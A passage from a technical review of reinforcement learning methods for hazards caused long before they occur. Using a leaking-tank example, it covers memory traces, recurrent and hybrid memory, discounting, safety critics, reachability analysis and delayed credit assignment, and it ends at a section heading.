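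The theorems hold for any tolerance, so the designer can choose a smaller one. To keep the probability of a burst below one in 100,000, the tolerance must fall from 0.01 to 0.00005, a factor of 200. In the example with ten states and g = 1/2, this lengthens the window only from 108 steps to 190. But the sample bounds of Efroni and colleagues grow with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, so the agent would need about 40,000 times as many samples. It would also cause bursts during that training, unless it learned in a simulator.

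A separate limit on harm is better than a smaller tolerance because reward can no longer offset bursts of harm. But it still limits only average harm, and the designer has to set it according to what probability of harm is acceptable. Where no probability is acceptable, an agent can instead track every state that remains possible, however unlikely, and avoid any action that is unsafe in any of them.

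### Running averages

A running average keeps some information about every past observation without storing them all. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, analyse a version called the *memory trace*. The agent updates its trace z at each step with

z_t = λ × z_{t−1} + (1 − λ) × y_t

Here y_t is the new observation and λ, the forgetting factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. If there are four possible observations, y_t is a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the observation that occurred and 0 for the others, and the trace is also a list of four numbers. When λ = 0, the trace is just the latest observation. Old observations fade more slowly as λ gets closer to 1.

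Eberhard and colleagues prove that if λ is a fraction between 0 and 1 and the observations take this form, two different finite histories never produce the same trace, so in principle no information is lost. But the traces can be so close together that no agent could learn to tell them apart. If two histories agree over the last m steps, their traces are at most √2 × λ^m apart. For m = 100, this maximum distance is 0.00004 at λ = 0.9 and 0.52 at λ = 0.99.

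An agent can exploit a tiny difference only if its policy changes sharply in response, and neural networks learn gentle functions more easily than steep ones. Eberhard and colleagues therefore ask how much data an agent needs if it can learn only functions whose steepness stays below some limit. When λ is below one half, traces and windows are equivalent in what they can represent and how much data they need. Above one half, traces can need far less data.

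In the T-Maze, a trace agent has much less to learn than a window agent. For a corridor of k steps, the complexity of what a window agent has to learn grows at least as fast as the number of observations raised to the power k. For a trace with λ = (k − 1)/k, it grows no faster than k raised to one less than the number of observations. With four observations and k = 10, ignoring constants, the figures are about a million for the window and a thousand for the trace. The difference is this large because the corridor looks the same at every step, so hardly any of the million possible histories ever occur.

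Eberhard and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One agent received a window as long as the corridor, and another received two traces, with λ = 0 for the present and λ = (k − 1)/k for the past. In long corridors the agent with traces succeeded more often, because the network needed for the long window became too large to train well. Traces also worked better on a prediction task with 11 possible observations, half of them random noise. A linear predictor using the trace needed 11 weights, while a full table of windows of length m needed 11^m entries.

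To choose λ, the designer needs some idea of the lag. A single event k steps ago adds (1 − λ) × λ^k to its entry in the trace. For the valve, with k = 590, that is 0.00003 at λ = 0.99 and 0.0006 at the best setting, λ = 0.998. The designer can scale up this entry before passing it to the network if nothing else writes to it. If the entry also records every routine use of the valve, recent routine uses will mask the one that mattered.

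Running averages work better for detecting slow drift than for detecting single events. Eberhard and colleagues analyse a two-state world with an unreliable sensor, and find that a λ above one half works best when the sensor is often wrong and the state rarely changes. The tank's gauge fits that description. Suppose the agent stores only two numbers, an average of the pressure with λ = 0.9 and another with λ = 0.99, both settled at the normal pressure before the drift begins. When the pressure rises steadily, the slower average falls further behind, so the gap between them reveals the drift. At a drift of 0.01 noise standard deviations per step, the gap reaches three standard errors after about 117 steps, and the agent would notice at step 127.

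However, the slower average, like any baseline that follows recent readings, limits how large the gap can grow. With these settings, a drift slower than about 0.0066 standard deviations per step never raises the gap to three standard errors. A fixed baseline can catch these slower drifts, and an agent has room to store both baselines.

### Tracking a changing state and recalling a distant fact

An agent in a plant where operators open and shut forty valves all day must update its record after every change to know which valves are open now. Researchers call this *state tracking*. They use *recall* for finding one detail among hundreds, such as what an inspector reported about valve 17 at step 10. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) adds *state-based recall*, where the agent has to track changes to know what to look up. For example, it might need the inspection report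 for whichever valve feeds the tank after several changes of pipework.

Attention is strong at recall because every observation stays available in full, but it is weaker at state tracking because it has no stored state to update at each step. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that Transformers still do well on many tasks that seem to need tracking because they can retrieve the answer from the full history. If the log reads "valve 17 opened" and later "valve 17 shut", the latest entry gives the valve's position. If every entry reads only "valve 17 switched", the model has to compute whether the number of switches is odd or even, which no single entry contains. Written reasoning helps because the model can put intermediate results into its context and read them back.

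A recurrent memory, by contrast, has a fixed size, so it has to discard details before it is clear which ones will matter. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves a minimum state size for *state-space models*, a family of recurrent networks, on a task that involves looking up one of many stored items. A model that succeeds 90% of the time needs a state of at least about W log W bits, where W is the number of different words. For a thousand words, this is around 10,000 bits, ignoring constant factors. A hybrid that adds attention can do the task with a much smaller recurrent state and a short attention window.

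Whether a recurrent network can track state depends on how it updates its memory. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* notes that state-space models with linear updates can express no more than an ordinary Transformer. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) use Gated DeltaNet, a linear design that is not subject to this limit. In the original version, each update can shrink a stored value or leave it unchanged. With a small change to the formula, an update can also reverse the value's sign, which is necessary for recording that a valve has switched between open and shut.

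Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model in which three quarters of the layers use Gated DeltaNet and the rest use attention. They compared it with Olmo 3, a similar Transformer that uses attention over a window of 4,096 tokens in place of Gated DeltaNet. In the comparison on RULER, a test of long-context skills, both models had learned to handle long texts by the same method.

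| Length of text (tokens) | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 |

With a different method of extending the context, the hybrid reached 85.0 at 64,000 tokens. The Transformer was better on short texts, where its windows covered everything. On longer texts, a recurrent summary of the whole past helped more than an exact copy of the recent part. The summary also takes less memory. At 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer of Olmo 3's size stores 512 mebibytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one mebibyte. The scores measure reading, not control, so they give only indirect evidence about agents that must foresee hazards.

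For control tasks, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such simple memories often do well. In general, updating a belief state involves adding up many possible transitions. If each action moves every state to one definite new state, with no two ending up in the same place, only one term in each sum remains. Taking logarithms then turns the rest of the calculation into addition:

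new log-belief = old log-belief, rearranged by the action + log-likelihood of the observation

The result is correct up to a constant that does not affect the probabilities. This update is linear, so a linear memory with one number per state can store an exact belief about the valve as long as the valve does not move.

If the world occasionally makes an unexpected move, with probability ε, an exact linear update is no longer possible. Zhao and colleagues use what amounts to a running average whose contents move with the world. Its error rate in identifying the state scales as ε log(1/ε), as does that of the exact calculation. The mistakes are likely to cluster just after an unexpected move, before new evidence has outweighed the old. If a valve slips open by itself, which may be the rarest and most dangerous event in the plant, this memory will continue to represent it as shut for a while.

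In another experiment, agents moved around a ring of 12 positions, three of which were traps. They could sense only which of four beacons seemed strongest, and their moves sometimes overshot or failed. Agents that used the exact belief state earned the most reward. Among memories trained from scratch, a standard state-space model needed 256 numbers to match a 12-number design that imitated the belief update. Neither did as well as a memory built from knowledge of the game. An engineer who knows how a plant behaves may gain more by building that knowledge into the agent's memory than by making the memory bigger.

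No memory helps much when the world is very random. For example, if a world has two states and is equally likely to switch or stay at each step, past observations provide no information about the present state. Memory is most valuable where causes persist, which is also where the guarantees for short windows fail.

### What training can teach a recurrent memory to keep

A recurrent network can retain information for more steps than its training takes into account. The standard training method, backpropagation through time, works backwards from an error through every earlier step to find how each stored value contributed. The computer must keep all those steps in memory, so nearly everyone stops the calculation after a fixed number of them, as *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) notes. Only the last T steps then contribute to the correction. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace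 Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this *truncated* form for reinforcement learning.

Suppose T = 100 and the tank agent makes a mistake at step 590 because it has not stored the valve's position. The correction reaches back only to step 490, so training does not change the computation at step 10 that should have stored it. The network may still keep the information by luck, or because it learned to keep similar information over shorter delays. To learn a long link directly, it needs a truncation length about as long as the link, as *From Eye-blinks to State Construction* (2020) found in tasks modelled on animal conditioning.

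Truncation can also leave irrelevant observations in memory. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) measured how much each past observation contributed to an agent's estimate of future reward. For one type of memory, roughly 90% of the estimate came from observations outside the segment that training could reach. The networks had not learned to ignore old observations that carried no useful information. A long memory horizon therefore doesn't guarantee a useful memory, and irrelevant old observations could hide a warning or trigger a false one.

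*Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property* (2026) shows that the accuracy of a truncated correction also depends on how much context lies on both sides of a step within a training segment. Near the start of a segment, the network lacks earlier history, and near the end, the calculation leaves out later errors. A designer who cuts plant records into training segments should therefore avoid cutting just after a warning sign, because the harm it warns of would then fall into another segment.

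In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested how much this training matters. They gave the recurrent part of a network random weights, froze it, and trained only the layers that process and read its contents. In a task where the agent had to recall a single bit, a linear recurrent unit succeeded every time at delays of up to 512 steps when trained and 256 when frozen. A gated recurrent unit, which learns when to overwrite its contents, reached 128 steps in both conditions. Across 18 other memory tasks, the frozen linear network scored 0.464 and the trained one 0.458.

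In these tasks, most of the ability to hold information came from the design of the network. Truncation therefore seems less serious for simple cues, since a memory that preserves almost everything for a few hundred steps doesn't have to learn what to store. But Wang, He and Jin also cite earlier experiments in which agents with frozen networks failed at tasks that required counting or accumulating evidence, which an agent must do when it watches for a slow-building hazard. A delay of 256 steps is also less than half the tank's cue lag.

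Designers can work around truncation in several ways. They can increase T, which uses more computer memory. They can use real-time recurrent learning, which needs no cut-off because it carries the necessary information forward, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the size of the network's memory, so doubling that memory takes sixteen times as much computation. A less demanding option is to include memory designed to fade slowly. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* showed that networks with such memory can learn links well beyond the truncation length, and *From Eye-blinks to State Construction* fed fading traces of each signal to a recurrent network as extra inputs. Because the trace keeps information about the old event in the current input, the network only has to learn how to use it.

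Attention avoids the problem for observations still in its context, because the correction passes to them directly from the decision. This helps explain how the Transformers tested by Ni and colleagues learned to use a sign from 1,500 steps earlier. No correction reaches an observation that has left the context.

Whatever the method, training shapes a memory around the outcomes that the agent values. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) argues that a recurrent memory needs to hold only the part of the belief state on which the best action depends. In the paper's analysis, this is the direction in which a change of state would most affect future cost. Most networks trained on reward alone did not represent this direction beyond what could be read off the current state. Nearly all did when training included an extra signal taken from the agent's own estimate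 of future reward. For a late hazard, that signal is only as good as the estimate. If the estimate gives a distant burst almost no weight, the signal does little to train the memory to keep the valve's position.

### Matching the memory to the hazard

The earlier advice to store the normal pressure explicitly applies to any warning sign the designer already knows. Each sign can be stored as a flag, a baseline or a slow average. The agent can then use learned memory for warning signs that nobody listed. The table assumes that the agent cannot detect the danger directly from its current sensor readings.

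| Type of hazard | Suitable memory | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The warning came a few steps ago, as with the speed of a moving robot | A short window | The number of histories grows exponentially if the window has to be longer |
| One known event happened long ago, such as a valve left ajar | A stored flag, or a slow trace reserved for that event | Nobody clears the flag after the repair, or other events overwrite the trace |
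| A noisy reading drifts slowly | Fast and slow running averages, plus a fixed baseline | The slow average follows the drift, and the baseline goes out of date |
| The state changes many times, as with forty valves in constant use | A recurrent memory that can reverse stored values, or a model of the plant that updates a belief state | Truncated training never teaches the memory what to store |
| Any one of many past details may turn out to matter | Attention over the full record | The detail has left the context, or the cost of a long context is too high |
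| The agent must track changes to know which detail to look up | A hybrid of recurrent memory and attention | Most of the evidence comes from language tasks, not control |
| The cause is rare and the harm is catastrophic | Any of the above that preserves the cue, with a separate limit on harm | Good average results conceal the failure |

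## Setting how far ahead the agent counts harm

An agent that still remembers the open valve must also treat the burst as worth preventing. How far ahead it counts harm depends mainly on the discount factor, the size of the penalty for harm and, if it has a separate predictor of danger, that predictor's horizon.

### What discounting does to a distant harm

Moving γ closer to 1 can correct an agent that gives a distant burst too little weight, but it also makes learning harder. At step 10, the burst's weight rises from 0.16% at γ = 0.99 to 53% at γ = 0.999. When an algorithm updates each situation's value from the estimate for the next one, a full round of updates is guaranteed only to reduce the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Cutting the error to 1% of its original size can take 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 458 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. A small, constant error in every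 update can also build up to 1/(1 − γ) times its size, which is 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. Designers therefore have good reason to look for the shortest horizon that will prevent the harm.

### Irrecoverable states and the penalty they require

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how short that horizon can be. In their example, a car is driving toward a pedestrian. At some point it is going too fast to stop in time, although it hasn't hit anyone yet. To avoid reaching that point, the driver needs to plan only as far ahead as the time it takes to stop.

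The engineer lists the states that count as *safety violations*. A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. The engineer does not have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing how the system behaves. Thomas and colleagues assume that once the system enters an irrecoverable state, a violation always follows within a fixed number of steps, H\*. For the tank, H\* is 50.

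They then change the problem on which the agent trains. An agent that reaches a violation stays there and receives −C at every later step. Call an action unsafe if it leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state, and let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. The lemma states that every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H\* − r_max

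The proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H\* steps and then pay C for ever, which is worth

[r_max (1 − γ^H\*) − C γ^H\*] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever and collect at least r_min at every step, for a discounted return of at least r_min / (1 − γ). Requiring the first quantity to be smaller than this return and solving for C gives the lemma.

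Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. For the tank, γ^50 is 0.605, so an unsafe action is worth at most 39.5 − 60.5C, while a safe one is worth at least 0. C must exceed 0.65 to guarantee that the safe action is worth more. Because the agent receives the penalty C at every step after the burst, this equals a single penalty of 65 at the moment of the burst, on a scale where a perfect run is worth 100.

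| Steps from the irrecoverable state to the harm (H\*) | Smallest C at γ = 0.9 | At γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 50 (the tank) | 193 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^45 | 23,000 | 1.7 |

A larger penalty can make up for a low discount factor, but only when the harm is not far ahead. If the penalty C were in the tens of thousands, a tiny error in the estimated chance of harm would outweigh every difference in reward.

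### Why the look-ahead can start at the point of no return

Leaving the valve ajar at step 10 is not an unsafe action by this definition, because the agent can still close it. The lemma therefore requires C to exceed 0.65, rather than the 621 that a 640-step gap would require. The agent may well leave the valve ajar to save effort, which does no harm if it closes the valve by step 600. The agent has to look ahead only far enough to cover the time from the point of no return to the harm, however much earlier the cause occurred.

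The values in the lemma assume that the agent will act as well as possible from then on, so the result is not guaranteed for an agent that has never learned to close the valve.

The result also depends on the agent knowing its present state, which it may have to remember. Suppose the penalty for a burst is 100 units of reward, the valve is ajar in one run out of 1,000, and the agent at step 600 has forgotten whether this is one of them. At γ = 0.99, it should weigh the burst at 0.06 units, instead of the 60 it would use if it remembered that the valve was ajar, so it will not check the valve if checking loses more reward than that. The designer could make the penalty 1,000 times larger, but then the agent would also lose reward by checking in the 999 runs where the valve is shut. An agent that remembers the valve's state needs neither the larger penalty nor the extra checks.

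Robots that rely on cameras have a similar problem. Many of them plan using a *latent state*, a compressed summary of recorded sensor data. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) explains that safety controllers that use this summary are designed on the assumption that it contains everything relevant to safety, and shows that they can produce unsafe behaviour when it does not.

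A poor summary can also make an agent overcautious. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three filters that block dangerous actions. Each uses a different summary, and all are set to miss the same share of hazards. The filter whose summary came from training on safety labels alone refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. With the other summaries, almost every safe action looked the same as some hazardous one, so the filter could not accept the safe action without also accepting the hazardous one.

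### Looking ahead with a learned model

Thomas and colleagues turned their analysis into an algorithm that learns to predict the next state and reward. It simulates the next 10 steps from states the agent has already visited, then trains the agent on a mixture of real and simulated experience. It sets C with the formula above, using the rewards seen so far.

They tested the algorithm with γ = 0.99 on four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling over, and the fourth had to do so without touching the ground with its head. Averaged over five training runs, the algorithm earned rewards similar to or higher than those of four safe-learning methods that had no model of the world, with far fewer violations. In a separate test, a larger C led to fewer violations but slower gains in reward.

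The comparison may somewhat overstate the algorithm's advantage. After tuning, the rival methods used a discount factor of only 0.5 or 0.6 for harm, so a fall 10 steps away counted for less than 1% of its size. The theory covers a more cautious agent than the one in the experiments. To guarantee safety with an imperfect model, the agent must plan for the worst of a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging over several models worked better, probably because planning for the worst case discouraged exploration.

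An agent that imagined 1,000 steps ahead instead of 10 could anticipate more hazards, but each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so errors compound. If each step increased the existing error by 1%, it would be 10% larger after 10 steps, 64% larger after 50, and about 580 times as large after 640. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies, such as regularly correcting the prediction with real observations, and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

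Longer predictions have become more practical. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses more models at once and adds layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. The normalization limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the starting point grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

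The lemma applies only when each action has one definite result. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to uncertain outcomes but do not test it in experiments. Let p be the probability of harm that the designer tolerates, and q the minimum probability that harm follows within H steps of an action that exceeds this limit. The extension works only if qγ^H is greater than p. With p = 1%, q = 50%, H = 50 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 2.4. However, Thomas and colleagues remark that q cannot exceed p. If so, no penalty satisfies their condition. The extension is therefore useful only where every action over the limit is far riskier than the limit itself.

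### Safety critics

A *critic* is a learned estimate of what will follow from a situation or an action. A *safety critic* estimates future violations separately from reward, so the designer can set how far ahead harm counts without changing the horizon for reward. The safety critic also doesn't need to simulate future states one by one.

The simplest way to set the horizon is to choose a number of steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic for a simulated four-legged robot. They labelled each recorded state according to whether the robot failed within the next H steps, and gave less weight to failures further away. They trained five copies of the critic and relied mainly on the more pessimistic ones. When the robot's next action would have reduced predicted safety too much, a filter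 changed the action as little as necessary.

If a critic of this kind used H = 25 for the tank, the burst would not affect its labels until step 625, which is 25 steps after the point of no return. H must be more than 50 for the burst to affect any label before that point.

Another approach is to discount harm according to when it first occurs. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, train a critic to estimate

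V(s) = E[γ_c^τ]

where τ is the number of steps until the first harm and γ_c is a separate discount factor for safety. Runs without harm count as zero. They use γ_c = 0.9 for harm and γ = 0.99 for reward. A value of 0.35 can then mean that harm is certain in 10 steps or that there is a 35% chance of harm now, so, as they point out, a low value may mean only that the harm is late. For a burst that is certain to happen in 50 steps, the value is 0.005.

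Their agent subtracts a penalty proportional to this value at every step, and the penalty grows when recent episodes have exceeded a limit on harm. On two of ten simulated tasks, it earned more reward with less harm than every rival method, though rivals did better on two others. In a navigation task, replacing the critic with one that adds up all future harm reduced reward and increased violations. Simsir and colleagues expect their method to help most when the agent can detect a hazard in advance and steer around it.

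Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, apply the same idea to agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings, and adopt the H\* assumption and penalty bound of Thomas and colleagues. They score each state by its worst discounted future harm, with a discount factor of 0.95, and label it unsafe if the score exceeds 0.5. A guaranteed harm of size 1 passes this threshold only when it is at most 13 steps away. In the tank, the label would change to unsafe at step 637.

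A critic that discounts harm by γ_c and has an alarm threshold of θ first warns of harm that is certain to occur about ln θ / ln γ_c steps ahead. With θ = 0.5, the tank's critic needs γ_c of at least 0.987 to give a warning by step 600. Simsir, Tao and their colleagues discount harm more steeply than reward, which suits robots that hit an obstacle or fall within a few steps. For a delayed hazard, the designer may need to discount harm less steeply than reward.

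A discount factor can represent the chance that the run continues. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) changes the horizon indirectly by making violations reduce that chance. A violation then takes away part of the agent's future reward, without a separate budget for harm. But the ordinary discount still shrinks this loss because it lies in the future.

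*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses *options*, actions that last many steps, such as driving to the next junction. A harm 50 steps away may then be only a few decisions away. In a driving task on a large map, a safety critic for options, learned during training, cut total violations by 87% and 83% compared with two other agents that used options.

### Reachability

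The critics above predict what will happen if the agent behaves as it did in the training data. *Reachability analysis* determines what the agent can still prevent. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) gives the standard definition. The designer chooses a safety margin h(s) that is negative in failure states. For the tank, it could be the bursting pressure minus the current pressure. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have from then on if it acts as safely as possible:

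V(s) = min { h(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the next state. This value is negative in failure states and in irrecoverable ones. With the valve ajar, it is positive at step 599 and negative at step 601, although the pressure has hardly changed. Nothing is discounted, so an inevitable burst counts in full however far away it is. Since it is too late to act once the value is negative, a filter must check where each action leads and block any action that would make it negative.

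For a small problem with known rules, the designer can find the dangerous states by working backwards. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, list the unsafe states at the last step, then move back one step at a time, adding each state in which every available action could lead to a state already on the list. For the tank, this process stops at step 600, because closing the valve leads to safety.

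The words "some chance" make this definition very strict. Suppose the valve has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming each time the agent tries to close it. Then no action at step 600 is completely safe, so that state joins the list, along with every earlier state back to step 10. An agent that accepts no risk must look ahead the full 640 steps and never leave the valve ajar. The shorter look-ahead is enough only if closing the valve later is certain to work or the agent accepts a small chance that it will fail.

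Xiong and colleagues' agent has to discover these states by experience. It starts by treating every action as safe, so it commits violations early in training. Xiong and colleagues prove that the total number of violations grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average per step falls toward zero. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

### λ-reachability and its results

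For larger problems, a neural network has to learn the reachability value, and the undiscounted equation is a poor guide because it has more than one solution. A critic that gives every state the same value, below the lowest possible margin, satisfies the equation perfectly. It treats every state as doomed, and training finds nothing to correct. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe an established remedy, which is to discount the equation. With h as the margin and s′ as the next state under the agent's policy, it becomes

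V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min { h(s), V(s′) }

This has only one solution, but it again limits how far ahead the critic can anticipate failure. If the margin is +1 until a failure and −1 from then on, V is 1 − 2γ^d at d steps before the failure. V turns negative 68 steps before the failure at γ = 0.99, but only 6 steps before it at γ = 0.9.

Chen and colleagues instead train the critic on stretches of random length. The length n averages 1/(1 − λ) steps, so λ = 0.5 gives 2 steps, 0.95 gives 20 and 0.99 gives 100. The training target is the worst safety reading in the stretch or the critic's estimate for the state at its end, whichever is worse. The target omits that estimate with probability 1 − δ^n, which guarantees a single solution for any δ below 1. As λ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value. At λ = δ = 0.99, each full round of exact updates at least halves the largest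 error, whereas the one-step discounted equation guarantees a reduction of only 1%.

The critics were tested on a humanoid robot that had to keep its balance and, in some tests, avoid balls thrown at it. The table shows what fraction of the maximum possible warning time each critic gave before a failure.

| Critic | Average look-ahead in training | Balance, simulated | Balls, simulated | Balance, real robot | Balls, real robot |
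|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, discounted | 1 step | 22% | 23% | 62% | 14% |
| λ = 0.5 | 2 steps | 57% | 45% | 84% | 49% |
| λ = 0.95 | 20 steps | 99.97% | 99% | 82% | 72% |
| λ = 0.99 | 100 steps | 99.98% | 99% | 81% | 74% |

In simulation, the longer look-ahead worked far better. In the balance task, the one-step critic classified about half of the states where failure was unavoidable as safe, compared with 0.2% at λ = 0.99. The one-step critic did worse partly because it learns more slowly. Its updates pass information about a failure back only one step at a time, and each critic had just 2,000 training updates.

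These critics predicted failures but did not control the robot, so the experiment shows that they gave earlier warnings but not that the robot fell less often. Chen and colleagues suggest using the same training targets to improve the robot's policy.

### What a longer horizon costs

On the real robot, the longest look-ahead was no longer clearly the best. In the balance task, λ = 0.5 had the highest average, although the differences among the three λ settings were small compared with the variation between trials. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy body sensors made the robot's distant future hard to predict. The longer look-ahead kept its advantage with the balls, which followed smooth paths and were tracked by a motion-capture system. The researchers recommend matching the average look-ahead to the usual time between the first sign of trouble and the failure.

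Ju and colleagues compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps by pushing their simulated robot, adding noise to its actions and moving it to uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the most consistent results. With one step, the filter often reacted too late. With 50, the critic was harder to train and more likely to overestimate danger in unfamiliar conditions, so the filter interfered more often. This reduced the robot's reward and sometimes increased its failure rate. Their list of settings gives a horizon of 5, but their text gives 25, so anyone repeating the work would need to check the code.

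Earlier warnings also brought more false alarms. Ju and colleagues compared their critic with one based on SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. On flat ground, their critic warned 30 steps before a failure on average and missed 8% of failures, while the SafeFall-based critic warned 12 steps before and missed 17%. But their critic raised false alarms in 7% of safe episodes, compared with 2% for the other. Its average warning came earlier than the 25 steps covered by its labels, so some of these warnings may reflect a general tendency to warn rather than a prediction of a specific failure.

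How the agent uses the prediction can reduce overcaution. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that a controller based directly on a reachability value never lets that value fall, even when the system is far from danger. Designers usually avoid this by activating the filter only near the boundary of the safe region. The tank agent could then use the bypass valve freely for most of the run, and the filter would force it to close the valve only as step 600 approached.

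## Linking a late harm to the action that caused it

An agent that gives a burst its full weight may still not know what to do about it. It also has to learn that the burst at step 650 came from the valve it left ajar at step 10, and not from any of its actions in between. Two basic ways of learning from outcomes handle this delay badly, for opposite reasons.

### Passing blame back and spreading it around

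Suppose an agent leaves a valve ajar, which puts it in situation 1. It then passes through situations 2, 3 and 4, after which a burst gives it a penalty of 1. The agent's initial value estimate for every situation is 0, and there is no discounting.

*Temporal-difference learning* moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

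Here α is the learning rate. With α = 0.5 and updates made as the agent goes along, the estimates change as follows.

| After burst | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.875 |
| 4 | −0.0625 | −0.3125 | −0.6875 | −0.9375 |

The estimate for situation 1 doesn't change until the fourth burst and reaches half its true value on the seventh. With a delay of k steps, the estimate takes about k/α bursts to reach the halfway point, or about 1,280 bursts for the tank at α = 0.5 and 6,400 at α = 0.1.

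*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its estimates can even grow exponentially with the delay. In the chain above, this happens if the learning rate shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of bursts so far. A delay of 20 steps would then take more than 100 million bursts. An agent that records its runs can learn much faster by replaying them from the end. If it updates situation 4 first, then 3, 2 and 1, some blame reaches situation 1 after a single burst.

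*Monte Carlo learning* updates its estimates only after a run ends, moving each one toward the total reward that followed. After one burst, all four estimates are −0.5, so the delay doesn't slow learning. But the agent also attributes the burst to everything else it did on the way, such as wiping a gauge in situation 3, and only comparison with other runs can show which actions were harmless.

That comparison gets harder as runs get longer. Suppose a burst reduces the total reward by 10, and each step adds a random reward with a standard deviation of 1. Over four steps, the total has a standard deviation of 2, so one run with the valve ajar and one with it shut may be enough to show the difference. Over 640 steps, the standard deviation is 25, and the agent needs about 115 runs of each kind before the difference reaches three standard errors. If it tests 640 actions this way, about one harmless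 action will look equally bad by chance.

Many algorithms mix the two approaches. Generalized advantage estimation, a common method, credits an action for later surprises, which are the amounts by which outcomes differ from current estimates. A surprise l steps later has a weight of (γλ)^l, where λ sets the mixture. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.2% after 100 steps and about 10⁻¹⁷ after 640.

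### Return decomposition

Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoid the delay by moving the reward. They train a neural network on finished runs to predict the total reward from the events so far, and give each step the change in that prediction:

new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

Suppose a burst tank gives a reward of −100. Before step 10, the network predicts a total of −1, because the tank bursts in one run in a hundred. At step 10 the agent leaves the valve ajar, and the prediction drops to −90, because the tank bursts in nine out of ten such runs. Step 10 immediately receives the difference, −89. If the tank later bursts, the step when it bursts receives only the remaining −10. If the agent instead closes the valve at step 300, the prediction returns to −1 and step 300 receives +89.

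The new rewards add up to the same total as the old ones in every run, so the best policy does not change. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this holds even when the predictions are poor. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward after any step is zero, so the agent can judge an action by averaging the immediate rewards it brings. The researchers compare this to a watch repairer who wants to know whether a brand is worth repairing. If she adds the average delivery cost to the repair cost from the start, she only has to learn the repair costs.

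On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, the method learned significantly faster than Monte Carlo learning and exponentially faster than a form of temporal-difference learning. It also raised scores on Atari games, most of all on those with delayed rewards.

The predictor can still miss the cause. By step 649 the pressure is high enough to predict the burst perfectly, so a network that reads the whole run can do so without using information about the valve. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the *explaining away* problem.

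In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) train the predictor by cutting each run in two at a random point and fitting a score for each part so that the two scores add up to the run's total reward. A run of 650 steps can be cut in hundreds of places, so it supplies hundreds of training examples. On simulated robot and maze tasks that gave a reward only at the end, this method worked better than earlier forms of return decomposition.

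### Memory, hindsight and synthetic returns

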